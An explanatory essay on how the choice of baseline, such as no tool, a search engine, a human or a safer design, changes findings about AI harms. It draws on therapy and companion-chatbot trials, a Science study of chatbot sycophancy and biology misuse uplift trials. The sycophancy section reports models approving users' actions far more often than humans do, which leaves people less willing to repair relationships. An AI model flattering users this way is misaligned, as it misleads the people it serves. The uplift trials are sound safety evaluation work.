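# How the choice of comparison baseline changes conclusions about AI harms

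## What a baseline is and how it can reverse a finding

A baseline, or comparator, is the situation, tool, person or period against which someone compares AI. Every claim that an AI system causes harm depends on a baseline, stated or not, because it implies that events would have gone differently without the system. Two careful people can study the same system, pick different baselines and reach opposite conclusions. This problem comes up in research on criminal misuse, electricity and emissions, false information and persuasion, and jobs.

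In an invented example, researchers give volunteers a harmful task in a safe, simulated setting and count how many complete it. With an AI chatbot, 12% complete it, compared with 10% using a search engine and 2% using no tool. The researchers also give the task to experts working without AI, and 40% complete it.

| Comparator | Success with the comparator | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
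| No tool | 2% | 12% | +10 points | 6 |
| Search engine | 10% | 12% | +2 points | 1.2 |
| Experts | 40% | 12% | −28 points | 0.3 |

A newspaper could report that AI makes people six times as likely to succeed. The chatbot's developer could reply that it barely improves on a search engine. A sceptic could add that a volunteer with the chatbot is far less dangerous than an expert without it. All three would have their numbers right. The comparison with an expert changes the person as well as the tool, so it shows how volunteers with AI rank against experts but not whether AI makes anyone more capable.

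### The terms and the arithmetic

Each row comes from the same subtraction:

effect of AI = outcome with AI − outcome with the comparator

Researchers use the comparator's outcome to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had used or released the AI system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. For example, a volunteer who has already done a task with a chatbot cannot then do it for the first time without one. Experimenters therefore assign people at random to a group that gets the AI or a control arm that does not, so that the groups are alike in other respects. Whatever the control arm gets instead (nothing, a search engine, a leaflet) is the study's baseline.

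Safety researchers usually call the improvement in people's performance "uplift", a term that is meaningful only when the control arm is stated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on the counterfactual it is compared with, and that even whether it is harmful or beneficial can depend on this choice. He compares this with drug trials, where the same drug can look beneficial against a placebo and useless or harmful against the existing treatment. He thinks no counterfactual is correct for every purpose, but that finding out how chatbots affect society requires comparing them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing.

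Absolute risk is the total risk, with no baseline subtracted. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on regulating AI risk, defines it as expected harm over a stated period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by the harm it would do. By this definition, a model's risk varies with the conditions in which people deploy it. Marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the risk under a baseline. If 1,000 people attempt the invented task with the chatbot, the absolute count of successes is 120. The marginal count is 100 compared with no tool and 20 compared with a search engine.

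*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains why companies often report marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating total risk, while a comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain. This is a fair reason, but a reader who sees only "little marginal risk" cannot tell whether the total risk is tolerable.

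### Ratios and differences

Even with a fixed baseline, a writer can summarize the same data as a ratio or as a difference, and the choice can change which result looks worse. Suppose AI raises the success rate at one task from 0.1% to 0.5% and at another from 40% to 60%. The first increase looks much worse as a ratio (5 times versus 1.5 times), but the second looks much worse as a difference (20 percentage points versus 0.4).

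This affects doctors too. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* reports an experiment in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take a heart drug. Among those who read that the drug would halve her risk of a cardiovascular death over ten years, 68% said they would take it. Among those who read that it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% said they would. Both descriptions fit the same drug, because halving a 2% risk of death raises the chance of avoiding it from 98% to 99%.

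Ratios have a real use all the same. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for one type of medical trial, points out that relative effects tend to stay more stable across groups with different starting risks, which makes them easier to carry over to a new population. Its warning is that a ratio alone exaggerates the effect when the outcome is rare. Hopewell, Chan and Collins (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the general reporting standard for randomised trials, accordingly ask for both measures whenever the outcome is a yes or a no. Few researchers comply: *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did so. (Medical writers call the subtraction an "absolute risk difference". In the vocabulary of AI risk it is a marginal quantity, which confuses people who read both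 literatures.)

The advice matters more than usual for AI misuse because the worst outcomes are rare. Interpreting a difference also requires knowing how many people attempt the task and how severe the harm would be. A success rate two percentage points higher than with a search engine means 20 more successes in 1,000 attempts and 20,000 more in a million. Whether the resulting harm is minor or disastrous depends on the task.

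### The families of baseline

Most comparisons in the study of AI harm belong to one of six families, and each answers its own question.

- No technology: how much harm depends on people having this kind of tool at all?
- An existing tool, such as a search engine: how much does AI add to what people can already do?
- A human: does AI do the task more or less safely than the person who would otherwise do it?
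- An earlier or rival AI model: what does this particular model add, given the models that people can already use?
- Another industry: how large is the harm beside one that society already knows and manages?
- An earlier period: what has changed since AI came into use?

Real studies rarely fit one family of baselines exactly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of a scenario first without large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and then with them. This is close to a no-technology baseline, except that the imagined attacker keeps every other tool. The method draws on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. It is hard to apply to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those scenarios have no AI-free version whose risk could be subtracted.

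Most misuse trials use an existing-tool baseline. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access by having people without specialist expertise attempt tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a human baseline for scoring bids for contracts. It compares an AI and a human working together with the old arrangement of two humans. Across 200 synthetic cases, the AI and human gave inconsistent decisions slightly less often than the two humans did, a gap of 0.2%. This supports the claim that the new arrangement is about as consistent as the old one. But there was no list of correct decisions to check against, so both could be consistently wrong.

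The easiest comparisons to make, those with other industries and earlier periods, are also the hardest to interpret causally. Comparing AI's electricity use with aviation's gives a sense of scale but does not show what would happen if AI stopped. A comparison with 2021 attributes every change since then to AI unless the analyst adjusts for other causes. Baselines made of AI models can also change over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, a fixed reference world without modern AI, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the models already available and so changes with each release. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the companies that build the most advanced models have no shared baseline, so two reports of low marginal risk may rely on different baselines.

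### Why harm is usually a comparison

We have assumed in the arithmetic so far that harm is a difference between two states of affairs. Most philosophers who write on harm also start from this assumption. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that an AI system could use. They motivated it with an example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 20 patients in 100 die. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, while about 10 of the 20 people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated. Doctors prefer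 treatment 1, but an algorithm that compares only survival rates would rate the two equally.

In simplified form, the harm of an action is:

harm = Σ P(y\*) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

Here, y is what actually happened to the person, and y\* is an outcome she might have had under a default action. P(y\*) is the probability of that outcome given what did happen, U measures how good an outcome is for her, and the sum runs over all possible y\*. The formula takes the larger of zero and the difference in utility, so only losses count. Gains go into a separate sum for benefit, and Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

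By this measure, treatment 1 benefits 30 patients in 100 and harms none, while treatment 2 benefits 40 and harms 10. Subtracting averages shows only the net benefit, which is 30 in 100 for both. A chatbot that helped 30 distressed users in 100 and one that helped 40 but hurt 10 would therefore look identical in a trial that reported only the average effect.

The formula's result depends on the default action, which Richens and colleagues leave to whoever asks the question. They regard "was this harmful?" as incomplete in the same way as "was this treatment effective?", because both questions leave out what the comparison is.

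*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a case in which the conclusion about harm depends on the default, or baseline, chosen. A hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans, and the system is more accurate than human doctors overall. It misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. Both sides agree that a human would probably have caught it. The family compares the death with the outcome of a human diagnosis and concludes that the hospital harmed the patient. The hospital replies that using the system was the best available policy, so the death should be compared with the outcomes possible under that policy, and that by this comparison it did no harm. The two sides agree about the facts, so more data on the scan would not settle the dispute. Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default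 action. They consider it a strength that their definition turns such disputes into open disagreements about the default.

Laws can also leave the baseline undefined. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative systems that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and cause significant harm, or are likely to. Tappin notes that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means with no AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with other sources of information. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover.

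Another objection is that, under this definition, each step in a series can look like an improvement or at worst a tie, while the last option is worse than the starting point. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a tuberculosis example with three options. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form, which is still worse than latent infection. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. But weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment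 would.

The circle arises because the method counts how many people lose but ignores how much. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which always gives a consistent ranking, but they acknowledge that in their example a suitable choice of utilities can produce any ranking of the three options. Their approach also avoids a practical difficulty, because applying the counterfactual definition requires knowing how each patient would have fared under both options, and a trial shows only one. Trial data usually give upper and lower limits for the number harmed, and an exact figure requires further assumptions.

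### Harm without a comparison

Some philosophers define harm without a comparison. On the non-comparative account, as Gardner (2014) defines it, an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state whose badness does not depend on a contrast with how she would or could have been. In Elizabeth Harman's version, the bad states are pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death.

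In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob ends up no worse off than he would have been, so the simple comparative account implies that Alice did not harm him, which few people will accept. Part of the appeal of Richens and colleagues' account is that it can reach the intuitive verdict that she did, by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and asking what Alice's theft did by itself. A developer could use the same reasoning as the simple account to argue that its model adds no risk because a rival would have released a similar one anyway. Anyone who doubts that argument can respond by holding the rival's behaviour fixed.

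The non-comparative account can miss harms to people who remain well off. Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings has surely harmed the winner, even though the winner is still rich. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh holds that a person suffers harm if she is either worse off or badly off. On that view, a patient whom a chatbot's bad advice leaves in severe pain has suffered a harm, even if a web search would have left her in the same pain.

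## Choosing a comparator from the decision and from what AI replaces

A claim of harm is usually a comparison, so anyone assessing one has to choose what to compare AI with. Two steps narrow the choice. The first is to name the decision that the finding should inform, because each decision has its own alternatives. The second is to find out what people would do without the AI, which is harder than it sounds.

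### Starting from the decision

A lonely person deciding whether to use a chatbot for company and relationship advice needs to know how it compares with the other ways she could spend the evening. The chatbot's developer, when deciding whether to make it less flattering, needs to compare two versions of it. The table gives a comparator for each of five common decisions.

| Decision | Comparator | For a companion chatbot |
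|---|---|---|
| Use it | The user's other options | Phoning a friend, watching videos, seeing a therapist, doing nothing |
| Redesign it | The same product with one feature changed | A version that flatters less |
| Release it | What people would use if the company held it back | Companion apps already on sale, or no app at all |
| Regulate it | What people and companies would do without the rule | The current version, compared with a compliant one or an app beyond the regulator's reach |
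| Assign blame | What the responsible party ought to have done | A version with the safeguards a careful developer would have added |

Evidence can settle most disputes about the first four comparators, because those disputes are about what people would do or what a developer could build. Assigning blame also requires a standard of conduct. In the brain-scan case that Beckers and colleagues describe, the hospital and the family agreed on the facts but disagreed about the standard.

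A study that suits one decision can mislead readers who use it for another. For example, a trial that finds a flattering chatbot worse than a blunt one is useful to the developer, but it is of very little use to a lonely person who may be choosing between the flattering chatbot and an evening of television.

### How drug trials match the control group to the question

Drug regulators have had to be explicit about the choice of comparator for decades. *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), usually called E10, sets out the options. It is a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on rules for testing drugs. The European Union's medicines agency, EMA, still lists it as the version in force.

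In a placebo trial, the control group takes a dummy pill that looks like the drug. Hope of improvement, medical attention and natural recovery affect both groups equally, so the difference between their outcomes isolates the effect of the drug itself. ICH calls this the "absolute" effect, although it is still measured against a baseline. A placebo trial does little to help a doctor choose between the new drug and an existing one.

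When the control group gets no treatment, everyone knows who is getting the drug, so the measured difference reflects people's expectations as well as the drug's effect. ICH therefore recommends this design only where researchers cannot disguise the treatment and the outcome is objective. Most chatbot studies lack an objective outcome because they ask people how they feel.

A trial that compares a new drug with standard care helps a doctor decide which to prescribe. In an add-on trial, everyone receives standard care and half also receive the new drug, which shows whether adding the drug improves on standard care alone. A therapy chatbot could work well alongside a therapist but badly as a substitute for one, so testing both uses would take two different trials.

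Palmer (2025) reports results for one digital anxiety programme against several comparators. Among participants who followed the protocol, anxiety fell by 1.6 standard deviations from its starting level, and the benefit over waiting for treatment was 1.3 standard deviations. The benefit over waiting fell to 0.8 in a stricter analysis that did not depend on following the protocol. The programme was "non-inferior" to face-to-face therapy, meaning that the data ruled out its being worse by more than a preset margin. A clinic with a long queue would care most about the comparison with waiting, while a patient who already has a therapist would care more about the comparison with therapy.

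A finding of "no difference" between two treatments can mean that both worked or that neither did in that trial. ICH's remedy is to add a third group that receives a placebo, which shows whether the established treatment had its usual effect. The guideline also explains how researchers can bias a comparison without changing the comparator. Recruiting patients who have already failed to respond to the old drug makes the new one look better. Comparing two painkillers mainly on the first few minutes of relief favors the faster one, even if the slower one lasts longer.

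Trials of digital treatments have rarely included an active alternative, the comparator that a doctor or patient would find most useful. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a review of 14 such trials, found that about half used a waiting list or usual care and the rest used sham versions of the treatment. Only one, a three-group trial, also included an active alternative.

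### Finding out what AI use replaces

Tappin argues for comparing chatbots with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. Researchers already know that effects depend on the counterfactual, he says, but the point gets lost by the time findings reach headlines and policy. He points to the same pattern in factual knowledge, where chatbots do better than no information and about as well as a web search. His comparison is difficult to apply in practice because there is no reference for what people do after a quarrel with a sister, as there is for the standard treatment for high blood pressure in drug research.

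The argument requires evidence of displacement, meaning which activities or tools AI use replaces, for whom and to what extent. Tappin lists several methods that researchers developed to study social media and could apply to chatbots.

Browsing records, which track what people click on, have already shown that fewer people visit source websites when a page includes an AI summary. But they don't capture what happens offline, such as conversations at home, so they are better for studying web search than emotional support.

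Surveys can cover offline life, but they depend on people's memories or stated intentions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". Some of these teenagers might otherwise have confided in a parent, but others might have told nobody, so the result is ambiguous evidence that AI displaces human conversation.

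Time-use diaries and phone prompts that ask people during the day what they are doing rely less on memory, but they don't record what people would have done without AI. If someone's chatbot use rises by an hour a week while her television time falls by an hour, the chatbot may have replaced television, or a new job may have changed both.

Trials in which people give up a service come closer to observing the alternative. Researchers ask randomly chosen users to stop for a few weeks and record what they do with the time. But quitting a service is different from never having used it. Drug researchers face a similar problem when they take randomly chosen patients off a drug to see whether it still helps. ICH warns that stopping can itself make patients worse, so that a drug that no longer helps appears to work, and that these trials tend to contain people who had already responded well to the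 drug. Likewise, someone who feels lonely in her first week without a companion app may be reacting to stopping itself, and she is probably not typical of everyone who has tried the app.

Widespread adoption also changes the alternatives. In Tappin's example, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot. A trial run several years from now could then show that chatbots compare well with the alternatives partly because chatbots had made those alternatives worse. For a person deciding what to do tonight, the right comparator is still whatever alternatives are available now. A government that wants to know how chatbots have affected social life would need to count the loss of available friends as part of the effect, and none of the methods above measures that loss well.

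### Therapy: a chatbot against a waiting list

Therabot is a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built to treat mental health problems. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group for all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks.

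That is good evidence that Therabot beat the waiting list. Dartmouth's press release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), also used two other comparators. It reported that symptoms among users with depression fell by an average of 51% from their own starting levels. ICH regards such before-and-after figures as lacking a proper control, because people also improve for other reasons. It lists depression among the conditions in which placebo groups often improve a great deal.

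The release also reported that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. The trial had no therapist group. Instead, Heinz and colleagues measured the bond between user and chatbot with a standard questionnaire and found scores similar to those usually seen in outpatient psychotherapy. Even if that comparison holds, it is about how participants felt about the chatbot and doesn't show whether they would have recovered faster with a therapist.

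The waiting list also has problems as a comparator. Tappin notes research suggesting that being on one may make symptoms worse, which would make any treatment look better. A person who expects a chatbot next month might also put off looking for other help. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, notes that the two groups in such trials have unequal contact. The systematic review *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* put waiting-list trials in a separate category because waiting is not comparable with a placebo.

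But a waiting list can be the right comparator, because therapists are scarce and some people's real alternative to a chatbot is months without treatment. The trial is most informative about them, and much less informative about people who could see a therapist next week, join a support group or use an older self-help program. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for an active control group and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a later review, also recommends larger trials, ideally with active comparators.

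The trial compared a chatbot supervised by staff with a waiting list. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate responses from the chatbot 13 times. An app that nobody monitors could do worse against the same waiting list.

### Loneliness: a stranger, YouTube and an empty room

Companion apps have a wider range of alternatives than therapy does, and *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them together. The study assigned online participants to one of five 15-minute activities. They talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, talked to the same kind of chatbot believing it was human, talked to another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone with no device. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after.

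| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

If we subtract the change in each comparison group, the chatbot's advantage is about 12 points over doing nothing, 4 points over YouTube and none over a stranger, although its own result is the same in all three calculations. About two-fifths of its advantage over doing nothing comes from people in that group becoming lonelier. Doing nothing is also the least realistic baseline, because few lonely people spend an evening sitting with no phone, book or pet.

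The evidence that the chatbot and YouTube affected loneliness differently is weak. The fall in loneliness was statistically significant for the chatbot and not for YouTube, but that alone does not show a difference between them. The statistics that De Freitas and colleagues report imply a standard error of roughly 2.4 points on the 4-point gap, so chance could explain the gap.

The analysis also left out many people. Of the 601 recruits, 305 failed a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question. Of those who talked to the disguised chatbot, 63% realized it was a chatbot. The results held when De Freitas and colleagues included the people who failed the check. Tappin still objects that dropping participants because of answers they gave after the treatment can bias the results, though he thinks similar results across several experiments partly offset this.

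YouTube is a small example of a baseline chosen because AI might replace it. In a preliminary study, De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people how they coped with loneliness. The most popular technological answers were social media and YouTube, followed by gaming, films and music, and nobody mentioned an AI companion. These answers are a better reason for choosing a control group than convenience. However, none of the five activities was time with a friend or relative, which Tappin considers the obvious omission.

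Later experiments ran longer and used other comparators. In one, people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week reported less loneliness on most days than people who did not. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), calls these reductions "momentary".

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) followed 296 first-semester university students for two weeks. Some texted every day with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend. Others texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, and a control group wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Texting with a fellow student relieved loneliness more than texting with Sam did. Students who used the chatbot did report less negative mood, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

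So a chatbot did as well as a stranger after 15 minutes in one study and worse than one after two weeks in the other. We can't attribute the change to time alone, because the studies differ in too many other ways. In the longer study, the students were at the same university and could become friends, and a fellow student who has become a friend is a different alternative from an anonymous person online.

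News reports can hide these distinctions. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that chatting with a bot may leave people lonelier. That could mean lonelier than they were before, or lonelier than they would have been after talking to a person. The trial by Li and colleagues supports a version of the second claim, which could be true even if the chatbot did some good.

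### Advice: who were the humans?

Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that chatbots affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do, which is the most prominent finding on chatbot flattery. They tested 11 AI models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. For each set, they calculated how often the models explicitly approved of what the person had done or proposed to do.

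The 49% figure comes from the advice requests, for which the human approval rate was 39%. The wording suggests that the models' rate was 49% higher in relative terms, or about 58%. But the paper also describes its figures as differences from the human rate, and a difference of 49 percentage points would put the models near 88%. Anyone who repeats the number should check which reading is correct.

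The humans in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint were professional advice columnists and writers of top-voted Reddit replies, according to a footnote. None of them knew the person asking, and readers had publicly voted for many of their answers. A friend who heard the same story might well be kinder, or at least more partisan. The researchers describe the comparison as a measure of how common flattery is, not a definition of how a model ought to behave.

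On the Reddit posts, the models approved in 51% of cases and humans in 0%. The human figure is zero because the researchers picked only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. This resembles ICH's example of recruiting patients for whom the old drug has already failed. The 51% is still evidence of how models treat people whom others condemn, but the gap does not measure how much more approving AI is in general. Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead of Reddit's.

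They then ran three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model, over eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those who got the non-flattering model.

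The control group here used an unusual model. Tappin quotes its instructions from one of the experiments, which told it to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. That is a sensible reason, but without a neutral group nobody can tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers had also asked for real conflicts that were ambiguous, and nobody had established who was at fault in them, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have owed no apology.

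Another of the experiments is relevant to displacement, although the researchers designed it for a different purpose. They showed 801 people the same written replies, telling some that the author was a person and others that it was an AI. Flattery had about the same effect on people's judgments either way. If this also holds for people the user knows, the harm from replacing a friend with a chatbot depends largely on whether the chatbot is more likely than the friend to take the user's side. Tappin's comparison therefore requires knowing how often friends take the user's side, which the study does not measure.

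### The case for comparing a product with a safer version of itself

Tappin accepts that the experiments show harm relative to an AI that does not flatter, but he objects to reading them as evidence that chatbots have made people worse at handling conflict than they would otherwise be. He suspects that most users would have turned to a spouse, friend or colleague instead, and that these people may flatter more than the non-flattering AI and possibly more than the flattering one.

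A defender of the *Science* study could reply that the behaviour of friends should not excuse a company. The developer controls how the model responds and can change it for every user at once. If a less flattering version would do less damage, the extra damage is avoidable, whatever people did before chatbots. A displacement baseline also makes a product look better when the alternatives are poor, so a careless therapy app would look harmless wherever nobody can find a therapist.

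Both sides can be right about the same product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 people at fault in a quarrel, 45 apologise after talking to a friend, 50 after consulting today's chatbot and 65 after consulting a redesigned one. Replacing friends with today's chatbot has then done a little good, adding 5 apologies per 100 quarrels, but its developer could add about 15 more by redesigning it. Comparing today's chatbot only with friends would make the developer look blameless, while comparing it only with the redesign would make it seem that people were better off before chatbots.

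Comparing two chatbot designs has the same limit as comparing a high dose of a drug with a low one. If both doses perform alike, the trial can't show whether they are equally effective or equally ineffective, so ICH advises adding a placebo group. A trial of two chatbots would similarly benefit from a third group of people who talk the problem over with whomever they normally would.

The safer design also has to be one that people would use. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to return to the model that gave them. If a developer made its chatbot blunter and half its users left for a flattering rival, comparing the chatbot's old and new versions would overstate the benefit of the change. A model instructed to condemn the user is probably not a realistic product, so the *Science* experiments work better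 as evidence that approval affects people than as an estimate of what a redesign would achieve.

For a developer choosing between designs, the safer version is the right comparator, provided the comparison accounts for users who leave. Tappin's comparator suits claims about what chatbots have done to society. A regulator may need both, because a rule can change the product and also drive people away from it.

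### "Otherwise" in the EU AI Act

The choice between these comparators is already a legal question. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to systems that use "manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to Tappin, a system can fall under the ban because of its effects even if nobody intended them, and neither the Act nor its guidelines give a method for determining what a person would "otherwise" have decided.

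The choice of baseline could decide a court case. For example, a woman might stop taking a medicine she needs after weeks of encouragement from a chatbot, then sue the company. If the baseline is no AI, her lawyers have to show that she would have kept taking the medicine without the chatbot. If it is the same chatbot without the manipulative technique, they have to show that ordinary answers would not have led her to stop. If it is whatever she would have turned to instead, the company could argue that she would have joined an online group hostile to the medicine and stopped anyway.

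The wording somewhat supports the second reading. The Act targets the techniques, so the natural way to test their effect is to remove them while leaving everything else unchanged. An experimenter could randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without the technique, much as Cheng and colleagues did with flattery. With this comparison, the company could no longer defend itself by pointing out that the woman would have found equally bad advice elsewhere.

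On the other hand, the test concerns what this person would have decided, so a prediction has to account for where she would really have gone for advice. A court could set the online group aside by using the holding-fixed move from the golf-club example, in which Eve would have stolen the clubs if Alice had not, but the court would have to justify doing so. As of mid-2026, Tappin knew of no major enforcement case that had tested the question.

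## Misuse trials: people with AI against people with a search engine

Researchers who study criminal misuse usually assume that people without AI would use a search engine. They give some volunteers an AI model and the internet, give others the internet alone, and compare how well the two groups do at a task related to causing harm. Most published trials of this kind concern biology. Two of the largest, both run with models from around mid-2025, seem to contradict each other. In one, AI made no detectable difference to whether novices finished a series of laboratory tasks. In the other, it more than tripled novices' accuracy on difficult biology problems. Both trials used the internet as the baseline, so the choice of baseline can't explain the difference.

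### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide what kind of attacker worries them, then recruit harmless people with similar skills. In the Amazon study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, participants for three of the four types of weapon needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. More than 2,000 people registered and 527 took part.

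The researchers then divide the participants between the groups, ideally at random. They can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they assign a substitute task, such as writing a plan that nobody will carry out, answering test questions or performing a safe laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. Every substitute leaves something out. The Amazon researchers, for example, acknowledge that their experts could only guess whether a written plan would work.

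Finally, graders score the results without knowing who had AI. In the Amazon study, at least two technical and two operational specialists scored each plan. The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used the model to revise an earlier plan. The improvement was material for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon then changed the model, and it no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

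The Amazon results also show why a control arm matters. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but the model materially outperformed the internet in only one of the two domains. Without that comparison, the domains would have looked equally worrying.

The control arm usually has internet access because an attacker already has it. If the control arm had no tools, the measured effect of AI would include everything that a person could have found by searching. In a 2023 classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, chatbots gave non-scientists information that could be misused. The exercise had no control arm, so it could not show whether a search engine would have given them the same information.

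### From the first trials to a release decision

The early controlled trials tested whether AI helped people plan attacks, and found little effect. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. The viability of the two groups' plans did not differ by a statistically significant amount (P = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

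OpenAI's trial, also published in 2024, recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Compared with the internet alone, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic reported a larger effect in 2025. In its trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, the ratio was 1.70. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. The ratios don't show how good the plans were, and a plan can score well and still fail in a laboratory.

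### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested the laboratory part directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

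An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Everyone worked alone, with a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Staff mixed the two groups' samples, and scientists judged them without knowing which group each sample came from.

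Three of the five tasks formed the core of a workflow for producing a virus, and the trial used a harmless one. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
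| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences after the warm-up was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner on average.

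Among people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was statistically significant, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). I give this result less weight because the analysis excludes people after random assignment and is one of many comparisons.

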